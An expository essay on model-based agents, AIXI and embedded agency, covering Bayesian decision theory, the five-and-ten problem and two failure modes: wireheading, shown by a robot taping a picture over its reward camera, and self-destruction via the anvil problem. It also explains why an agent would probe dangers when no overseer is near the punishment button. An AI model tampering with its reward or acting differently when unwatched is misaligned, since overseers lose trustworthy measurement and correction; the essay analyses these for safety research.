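# Self-representation, wireheading and self-destruction in model-based agents

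## The agent, its world model and the two failures

A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting what each one would lead to and scoring the predicted results. It makes these predictions with its world model, a set of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability. A chess program is an easy case because nothing on the board can reach the computer that chooses the moves. A robot in a workshop is a harder case because its arm can reach its own computer, its sensors and the wire that carries its reward. A complete model of the workshop would therefore have to include the robot, and the part that does so is called the self-model.

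Such agents can fail in two ways that relate directly to the self-model. In wireheading, an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what its designers wanted to measure. In self-destruction, an agent damages or stops the physical process that computes its choices. Both failures can occur without a programming error, even when the agent calculates perfectly from the model and score its designers supplied.

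### A robot, a camera and a press

One example is a robot whose job is to drop bolts into a bin. A camera above the bin counts the bolts, and at every step the count sets a reward between 0 and 1. Doing the job as intended gives a reward of 0.6 per step. If the robot tapes a picture of a full bin over the lens, the camera counts a full bin from then on and the reward is 1.0 per step. A press in the corner can crush the robot's computer.

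The robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81. A constant reward of *r* per step is therefore worth *r*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r*. Working honestly forever is worth 6, and keeping the lens taped forever is worth 10.

### Expected utility and Bayesian learning

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *x* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

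$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid a)\,U(x)$$

For the robot, an outcome is a whole future stream of percepts. A percept is the observation and reward the agent receives at one step. The utility of a stream is the discounted sum of its rewards.

The probabilities come from the robot's hypotheses. Suppose it has two. Under "Bin", reward depends on the bolts in the bin, and under "Image", it depends on the bolts in the camera's picture. The robot initially assigns probability 0.9 to Bin and 0.1 to Image. It considers a plan to tape the lens and then stop working. The plan yields 0 under Bin and 10 under Image, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Honest work yields 6 under either hypothesis, so the robot keeps working.

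Evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule, in which *h* is a hypothesis and *e* the new evidence:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

While the lens is clear, Bin and Image give every percept the same probability, so a thousand days of ordinary work don't change their weights. Then a poster of bolts slips in front of the camera and the reward jumps to 1.0. If Bin gave this percept a probability of 0.01 and Image gave it 0.9, multiplying by the old weights gives 0.009 and 0.09, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.09 for Bin and 0.91 for Image. The robot has reasoned correctly and learned something true about its reward, and the plan with the tape is now worth about 9.1.

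An agent of this kind predicts with a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all its hypotheses according to their current weights. If something happens that a hypothesis gave probability zero, that hypothesis's weight drops to zero and stays there. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, therefore presents Bayesian learning as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation.

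### AIXI

AIXI takes this scheme as far as it will go. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe it as a proposed answer to the question of how one could solve artificial intelligence with infinite computation. In place of two hypotheses AIXI has every environment that a program could generate, and it gives simpler environments more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the resulting mixture the "world model" that AIXI plans with. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts a somewhat simplified version of the agent into one line:

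$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes every program that turns the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ into exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits contributes 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that contradict the agent's past percepts drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step *k* to the last step *m*; the robot's discount factor serves the same purpose as that cut-off. The alternating "max" and "Σ" describe the agent's planning. At each future step it takes the best action, averages over the percepts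 that might follow, and goes on to the next step. The two operations alternate because a later choice can depend on an earlier percept.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. An action that reduces its uncertainty about the environment helps it collect more reward later, and the formula already includes that reward.

### Standing outside the world, or in it

In Hutter's formula, the program *q* takes the agent's actions as inputs, and no hypothesis describes where those actions come from. An agent modelled this way is dualistic, or Cartesian, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this means nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, the rule by which it turns histories into actions.

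In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game.

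Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, so she has no function to feed inputs into. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can improve herself, and other things can damage her. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they understand how Alexei works, thanks to AIXI, but don't have the same kind of understanding of Emmy and want it.

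In the dualistic picture, a program *q* can describe the robot's arm, the camera, the tape and the wire that carries the reward, and AIXI can learn all of that from experience. But the picture does not naturally include the computer that produces the actions.

### Wireheading and self-destruction

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word "wireheading" to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Writers on artificial agents use the word for interference with different stages of measurement. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses it for shortcutting the reward sensor, as the taped lens does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement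 Learning* (2019) uses it for tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output. In the workshop, that would mean rewriting the software that counts the bolts. The taped lens is also a small version of the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent set its own observations.

Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward. They describe ordinary reward hacking as cases where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. In one of their examples of reward hacking, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that the object looked grasped. The gripper never touched the camera, but it made the camera's image misleading, much as the picture over the lens does.

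They also prove when wireheading is optimal. Their lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action is available in every state and always yields the full reward of 1, and that honest actions yield at most *r*_task, which is below 1. With discount factor γ, constant manipulation is worth 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. One honest step followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most *r*_task + γ/(1 − γ). Constant manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*_task, which is positive for any discount factor. In the workshop, taping at once is worth 10, while one more step of honest work before taping is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6.

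The example depends most on the assumption that the picture and the tape are already available. A real robot would have to find them. If the preparations take *n* steps without reward, the plan is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 6.56 for four steps and 5.90 for five. A delay of five steps would stop this robot from wireheading, but this protection is weak because it depends on the discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, wireheading would still be the better plan after fifty steps without reward.

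Analysing self-destruction requires a definition of an agent's death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point at which the environment produces no further percept. A policy maps histories that end in a percept to actions, so without a new percept there is no next action. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly as it would treat a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The press is therefore worth 0 from the moment it closes, compared with 6 for honest work, and a robot that knew this would avoid it.

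A robot may destroy its own computer if it does not know that its actions depend on it. In Hutter's formula, every program *q* receives an action at every step up to *m*, even if the machine that was supposed to choose the action has been destroyed. The anvil argument holds that AIXI might therefore destroy its own hardware. A robot that puts its computer under the press while expecting rewards to continue has made a false prediction about itself. A wireheading robot, by contrast, predicts correctly, since the reward really is 1.0 once the picture is up, and the fault lies in what it was built to maximise.

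### Grain of truth and grades of computability

Bayesian learning can only shift weight among hypotheses that the agent already has. Most of its guarantees therefore require a "grain of truth", which means that the agent must give positive probability to the process that generates its percepts. If the agent is part of that process, its hypotheses must include the agent too.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that even without a grain of truth, a mixture's total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds that of a hypothesis *h* by more than log(1/*P*(*h*)), where *P*(*h*) is the weight the hypothesis started with. For a hypothesis that started at 0.1, the excess is at most 3.3 bits over the agent's whole life. But the weights may oscillate forever, and the agent's beliefs about causes and hidden quantities may be badly wrong. The known results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed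 to how well it predicts, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

The condition is harder to meet when the world contains another reasoner. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each is tempted to defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed time, or until it meets a defection, and to defect from then on. The best reply to any such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider "tit for tat" possible, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside the enlarged set, and neither player's hypotheses cover what the other will actually do. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because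 a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about.

Computability theory gives "more powerful" an exact meaning. Two conditions weaker than computability matter here. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. An example is the total weight of all programs that print a given string. One can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight when it prints the string. The sum only rises, but a program that is still running may add to it later. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if they go up and down on the way. For example, to guess whether a program will ever stop, one can answer "no" until it stops and "yes" afterwards. The guess changes at most once and ends up right,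 but no general method can determine whether a "no" is final.

AIXI's mixture and the environments in it are lower semicomputable, but its choices are harder to compute. Hutter described them in 2012 as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter showed that, with an unlimited horizon and the original definition of value, they are not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and possibly no finite amount of computing will reveal the tie. The other is that the original definition of value assumes the agent survives for ever. A version that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and computes value step by step, is limit computable. Even so, AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, and it has no grain of truth for a world that contains AIXI as a working part.

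### Three things taken as given

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that "maximise expected utility" does not fully specify an agent, because it leaves open which possible realities the agent considers and how a world model scores the agent. Bayesian decision theory takes three such matters as given. The first is what the hypotheses describe. An agent inside the world needs hypotheses that include itself, because its actions can change its own computer. The second is what utility is a function of. If a robot can reach its own camera, utility defined on the bolts recommends different actions from utility defined on the count. The third is the results of all calculations, an assumption known as logical omniscience. Some of those calculations are the agent's own, and it may have no way to learn their results except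 to run them.

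## What Bayesian decision theory says about an agent's own acts

The expected-utility formula needs the probability of each outcome given an action, *P*(*x* | *a*). It leaves open whether the agent also assigns a probability to its doing *a*. AIXI doesn't need this probability, because its actions come from outside the world it models. An embedded agent's action is an event in that world, so a complete world model would have to give it some probability. The two classical versions of Bayesian decision theory, Leonard Savage's and Richard Jeffrey's, disagree about whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own acts.

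### Savage and Jeffrey

Savage distinguishes states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, whatever the agent does. A consequence is something the agent cares about, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In the workshop, the states are Bin and Image, and taping the lens is an act that has a good consequence only in Image. To compare it with honest work, the robot needs probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences. It does not need a probability that it will tape the lens.

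Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, stresses that Savage only restricts what may have a probability within a given decision, and makes no claim about what kind of thing an act is. For example, whether the robot will tape the lens on Friday can be a state with a probability in Monday's decision about oiling its arm, but in Friday's decision about the lens it is an act and has no probability.

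Jeffrey drops the division. For him "the robot tapes the lens" is a proposition like "the bin is full", and both have a probability and a utility. He scores an act by the probabilities of its results given the act, and the usual definition of these is a ratio:

$$P(x\mid a)=\frac{P(x\ \&\ a)}{P(a)}$$

This suits an embedded agent, whose acts are events like any others. But the formula now divides by *P*(*a*), so the agent must assign a nonzero probability to every act it considers.

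### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding among them. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent never gives its options probability 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, and Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

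The main argument that an agent has no probabilities for its own acts starts from the idea that probabilities guide action and therefore show up in bets. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains, and an agent is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. The agent's betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and on this view that is its probability for rain. Now suppose the ticket pays if the agent itself does *A*, when it would otherwise prefer *B* by 4 units. If the ticket costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 outweighs that preference, so the agent buys the ticket and does *A*. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to prize is the same, but the gain is only 2, so the agent declines. Its choice depends only on the gain, so it has no betting rate for *A*, and hence no probability for it. This is Rabinowicz's reconstruction of a terse passage in Spohn.

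Levi reaches the same conclusion by another route. Suppose the agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers it a ticket that pays *S* if it does *a*. Since it chooses the ticket and the act together, it can pay up to *S* for the ticket, do *a* and lose nothing. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, it is certain that it will do *a*. But Levi also holds that an option is not open to an agent that is certain not to take it. Only the best options would then be open to a rational agent, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

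Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's agent should buy the ticket only if it is sure that it would then do *A*, and the weak thesis forbids such certainty about its own choice. Against Levi, he argues that an agent may be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if the swerve is in any doubt. Levi answers that the bet and the act are both under the agent's control by hypothesis, so the agent has no doubt about either. That seems right for the case he describes, but a bet that the agent can settle itself reveals its preferences and very little about its expectations.

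Rabinowicz grants that betting rates for one's current options do not exist, but he rejects the claim that probabilities are always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects it too. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it, so offering the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Levi writes that his argument always depended on equating probabilities with betting rates. He allows that an agent may have probabilities of some other kind for its acts, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for the purposes of deliberation.

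The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether an agent has any use for probabilities of its own acts. Spohn says it has none, since an agent picks the act it likes best however probable that act is. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save effort by giving less thought to options it is unlikely to take. He also points to decisions in which leaning towards an option changes the case for it. If a traveller believes that Death has predicted which city he will choose, leaning towards Damascus is evidence that Death is waiting there, which makes the other city look better. Hájek adds that an agent may be certain it will choose rationally and still have to work out which choice is rational. Until it has done so, several options remain possible for it. An agent that needed no time to work this out would not deliberate.

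In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the dispute over whether agents can assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating is about words. Frank Ramsey, who first defined degrees of belief through choices among bets, would count a half-formed decision as an intention, while the decision theorist Jim Joyce counts it as a self-fulfilling belief. Liu and Price imagine a man who carries a digital assistant that predicts his choices. He has probabilities for his own acts only if we count the assistant as part of him. This more or less settles that artificial agents can have such probabilities, because a designer can build the predictor into the agent.

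Building a predictor of an agent's acts into the agent does not make the predictor accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone tells him he will probably do. A machine that predicts people with 99% accuracy must fail to predict Bob once he sees its output, and Bob must fail to predict himself for the same reason if the machine is part of his own head.

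The strong thesis also costs more than it first appears to. Suppose an event *E* is more or less likely depending on whether the agent does *A*. Rabinowicz notes that the probability of *A* then follows from the others:

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not-}A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not-}A)}$$

If the robot assigns a full bin tonight a probability of 0.7 overall, 0.9 given that it works and 0.1 given that it doesn't, those numbers imply a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 that it will work. To avoid assigning a probability to its own act, the robot must also assign no overall probability to a full bin, or to anything else that depends on its choice. Hájek regards such gaps as a serious defect. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find them harmless, like the blank on an airport arrivals board while it updates. The robot can still plan, because planning needs only the probabilities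 given each act, but it lacks a complete forecast of its own world while the gaps remain.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Once acts are events in the world, they can also be evidence about it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastinating and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. They model a single decision with a hidden state *s*, which influences both the act *a* and the percept *e*. Two rules for predicting the percept are then available:

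$$\text{Evidential:}\quad P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{Causal:}\quad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

An evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state *s* on the act it is considering. A causal agent does not, because its act has no influence on *s*. *do(a)* means that the causal agent treats the act as set from outside and ignores whatever normally leads to it. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) states the causal rule with "dependency hypotheses" in place of hidden states. Each hypothesis specifies completely how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does.

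The two rules give different answers in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque one holds either a million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put in the million if it expected the agent to take one box, and left the opaque box empty if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent values one box at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and two boxes at 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the million being there and compares 1,000,000*p* with 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so it takes both. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

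An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect similar problems to be common, especially for an AI whose source code others can read. Levi does not accept Newcomb's problem as a proper decision, because setting it up requires probabilities for the agent's own options. Jeffrey also came to doubt that it was a real decision. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that beliefs about one's immediate acts are so close to the causes of those acts that a deliberating agent can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation.

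Another example counts against the evidential rule. A parasite makes people sick and also makes them fond of cats, and an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose one person in five has the parasite, and that carriers pet kittens with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3. Petting then raises the probability that the agent is a carrier from 0.2 to 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. If sickness has utility −10 and petting has utility 1, an evidential agent does not pet the kitten, even though petting cannot infect anyone, while a causal agent does.

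Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act many times. Their world model gives probabilities to the hidden state, to each percept and to each of the agent's own future actions, so it contains a self-model. Later designs learn such a model from experience. With repeated actions, the evidential theory has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the next percept, while a policy-evidential agent also uses the actions it plans to take afterwards.

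A variant of the kitten case shows how the action-evidential and policy-evidential agents differ. At step one, the agent can buy a pill for 3 that prevents the sickness, which would otherwise strike carriers of the parasite immediately. The kitten arrives at step two, when the agent has nothing left to lose by petting it, so both agents plan to pet it. If buying the pill is no evidence about the parasite, the action-evidential agent puts its risk at 0.2, for an expected loss of 2, and declines the pill. The policy-evidential agent counts its planned petting as evidence, puts the risk at 0.43, and buys the pill. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension, because setting a later action from outside gives the agent no evidence about earlier percepts.

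All these definitions require the model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state. Otherwise the agent could not consider an action by conditioning on it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model wrong about the agent, whose actual policy is deterministic, but they assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning.

### The five-and-ten problem

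Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how, without that requirement, an agent can go wrong by knowing itself too well. The problem is a trivial choice in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

In the probabilistic form, the agent is certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it conditions on taking it:

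$$P(\text{gets }10\mid \text{takes }10)=\frac{P(\text{gets }10\ \&\ \text{takes }10)}{P(\text{takes }10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

If an agent is certain that it will not take the ten, calculating the expected utility of taking it means dividing by zero, so the agent cannot find out that the ten is better. Such certainty is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1. If an agent knows its own program, and its choice follows from the program, it already knows its choice. Hájek would prefer to take conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. That removes the division by zero, but the agent's other beliefs no longer determine the expected utility of taking the ten, and it could consistently expect to get nothing from doing so.

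The proof-based form uses no probabilities. The agent knows its own source code and that of its world, a program that outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent searches for a long time for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I output 5 the world outputs *x*, and if I output 10 the world outputs *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, which nobody would expect, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

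It finds one because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable". The theorem states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself:

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

Let *P* be the sentence "if I output 5, the world outputs 5, and if I output 10, the world outputs 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. With enough time, the agent's search finds a proof.
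2. In *P*, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The world then outputs 5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. Hence, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this too.
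6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every sentence the agent has proved is true. But "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is vacuously true, because the agent never takes the ten, and it never takes the ten because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent that stopped searching for proofs early would have taken the ten by default.

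This agent is admittedly slightly rigged, because it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. A fairer agent would search for any proof that links both bills to payoffs, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it finds. In the simple world it takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the world runs on a program that gives exactly the same results and is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

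The right answer is obvious from outside the problem, because we can put different agents into it and compare their winnings. Doing so already divides the world into an agent and the rest of the world, which responds to it. Savage's theory assumes this division from the start, but an agent inside the problem has to find it for itself.

### Uncertainty and exploration as remedies

Making the agent uncertain of its own act removes the zero in the denominator, as the positivity requirement of Everitt and colleagues does, but it doesn't make the resulting expectations sensible. Even an agent that knows its program perfectly can be uncertain in this way, because its hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. The agent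 therefore expects going right to turn out terribly, so it keeps going left. A causal agent would not treat going right as evidence of damage, but it would need to know what happens when an undamaged agent goes right, which in its experience never occurs. Uncertainty doesn't block the proof-based argument either. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%.

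Random exploration gives the agent real data. With some small probability ε it takes a random action, and over many similar choices it can learn that taking the ten pays ten, provided its hypotheses can represent the truth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is a milder form of Bob's habit.

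But exploration reveals what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a one-off. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy would never get the job. (Updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what its earlier self would have committed to, handles such cases better.)

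Exploration also causes direct losses. If an agent explores in one round out of a hundred and then picks either bill with equal probability, it loses an average of only 2.5 cents a round. But if closing the press on its own computer is one of four actions the robot in the workshop can take, exploring at the same rate will destroy the robot after 400 steps on average. The robot learns nothing from this because it receives no percept afterward.

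## AIXI and the anvil: why an ideal Bayesian agent may destroy itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, has claimed that AIXI might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens. AIXI explores only when it expects the value of the knowledge to outweigh the harm, so it ought to be safer near a press than a robot that explores at random. But it would not count its own destruction as a harm, because it expects to keep perceiving and acting whatever the anvil does.

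### Why AIXI might expect to survive

Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) presents the case as a dialogue with Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. The core argument has four steps.

1. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and put out percepts. Some of them may describe its computer down to the last transistor, but only as one more object in the world.
2. AIXI plans ahead, and in its plans every later action comes from the same calculation, made with its memory intact. This belongs to the formula that defines AIXI and not to any hypothesis, so no evidence can change it.
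3. In AIXI's model, damage to the computer can therefore change what it will see and what its arm will do, but it cannot stop the choosing.
4. When AIXI considers dropping the anvil, it works out only which percepts would follow. If they look rewarding or informative enough, it drops the anvil.

Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in its own hardware as part of its observations. AIXI would learn to predict the readings very well, but it would still plan as if its future choices follow from its present memories, even if it had just predicted that the chips holding those memories would be destroyed.

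Watching other agents die doesn't help much either. A person who sees an anvil kill someone concludes that anvils are dangerous to people, and so to himself. AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so it has no reason to class itself with the agents it watches. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. But AIXI*tl* itself needs about *t* · 2^*l* steps. Even with *l* at 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit for the programs it considers, so it is not among its own hypotheses either.

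Bensinger is cautious about what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil lands. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on the lens blurs its view, it might expect smashing the camera to give it a clearer view.

### Giving AIXI a hypothesis of death

An obvious repair is to include programs that halt, or that print a special "death" symbol and then nothing else. Bensinger replies that such programs would carry too little weight, because removing the halting rule from any program that reproduces AIXI's experience so far and then halts gives a shorter program that fits the experience just as well and predicts that it will continue. Xia objects that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a good predictor expects 2 and then zeros for ever, so it can foresee an ending it has never met. Bensinger answers that an agent's percepts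 on the way to a cliff are nothing like a countdown, and that for AIXI, predicting death would be like predicting the word "pineapple" after seeing only numbers.

This argument makes it unlikely that death will be AIXI's leading hypothesis, but a hypothesis with little weight can still affect a decision. Suppose the shortest program in which percepts stop at the press is ten bits longer than the shortest in which they continue. Death then has about 1/1,024 of the weight. A robot whose future is worth 6 would count the risk as a loss of about 0.006. It would avoid the press if it had nothing to gain there, but it would enter for an expected gain of 0.01.

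It is less clear than the halting example suggests that the programs that carry on are shorter. Cyan, a commenter on the dialogue, argues that a program simulating ordinary physics has to make a special exception for one lump of matter if percepts are to continue after that lump is in pieces. Another commenter, itaibn0, replies that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must already single out that lump, because the program has to feed AIXI's actions in there and read the percepts off. Both points seem right, so the comparison depends on what a program's rule for reading off percepts produces when there is no working camera. Neither commenter offers a pair of programs to compare.

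A third commenter, V_V, points out that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which AIXI controls the next action and a subroutine inside the world controls the later ones. In such a world, AIXI can work out that an anvil that destroys the subroutine would also end its reward. V_V admits that the subroutine could only approximate AIXI. Such a hypothesis also loses weight once its subroutine chooses differently from AIXI and it predicts the wrong percepts as a result. Bensinger accepts that AIXI's hypotheses include simulated experts who fully understand AIXI's situation, but he doubts that AIXI would ever give them enough weight to follow their advice.

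### Ignorance or a faulty prior

One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on these arguments replied that any learner may drop an anvil on itself before it learns what anvils do. V_V likewise argues that trial and error is dangerous wherever mistakes are irreversible, regardless of whether the agent can represent itself. Cyan adds that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents hadn't watched them.

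Bensinger answers that a newborn drops the anvil because it has seen too little of the world, whereas AIXI drops it because of its initial assumptions, a problem that more data will not fix. He adds that his criticism would fail if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

The anonymous researcher's reply weakens the third step of the argument. For the purpose of choosing an action, death is no different from a world that turns black for ever and gives no reward. Such a world is computable, so AIXI has a hypothesis that is close enough to death for practical purposes. AIXI can also represent damage that alters its behaviour. If a fault makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right, this is equivalent to a world in which choosing "right" moves the left arm. It is still disputed whether anything in AIXI's experience would raise the weight of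 the death hypothesis before it is too late.

### Teaching AIXI to avoid the anvil

Hutter suggests that a human could watch AIXI and reward or punish it with a button, which the anonymous researcher compares to raising a child. Xia proposes lowering AIXI's reward slightly whenever it lifts the anvil or walks towards a cliff. AIXI is very good at extrapolating patterns, so it should soon learn to avoid both.

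Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers punish, and they can't punish a danger they fail to notice. The small punishments would also give AIXI no evidence about the bottom of the cliff, where it may suspect there is a large reward. To rule out the jump, the trainers would have to make it fear a loss about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and that fear might then dominate everything else it does. Finally, AIXI would notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment. It would have good reason to find out what happens at the cliff when nobody is near the button, and it would find that no punishment follows.

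Teaching AIXI through near misses with its hardware also has limits. Engineers could hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down, but if they tamper with its recent memory, they may erase the lesson. Xia also suggests running AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if it loses the body. Bensinger replies that AIXI is too good a scientist to keep that belief, because the evidence also fits the truth, which is that its engineers once put it in an unpleasant simulation.

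A suggestion by itaibn0 avoids several of these difficulties. Suppose AIXI runs on machines in several cities, which pool their data. When one machine breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. A short program that treats all the machines alike would then predict darkness everywhere once the last one breaks. Partial loss resembles total loss closely enough for AIXI to predict one from the other by ordinary induction. The proposal deals only with destruction, though. As itaibn0 says, it is much less clear what AIXI would learn about cutting the cables between the machines, which would split it into several agents.

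Bensinger is somewhat encouraged that people don't drop anvils on their own heads, and suggests that this is because they understand themselves as part of nature. But people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it injure themselves badly. Human caution is therefore weak evidence that good reasoning alone would keep an agent from destroying itself. A robot's designers could wire in something like pain. This would warn AIXI of damage before it knew what its body was, but only the kinds of damage that the sensors detect.

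### Learning from altered actions

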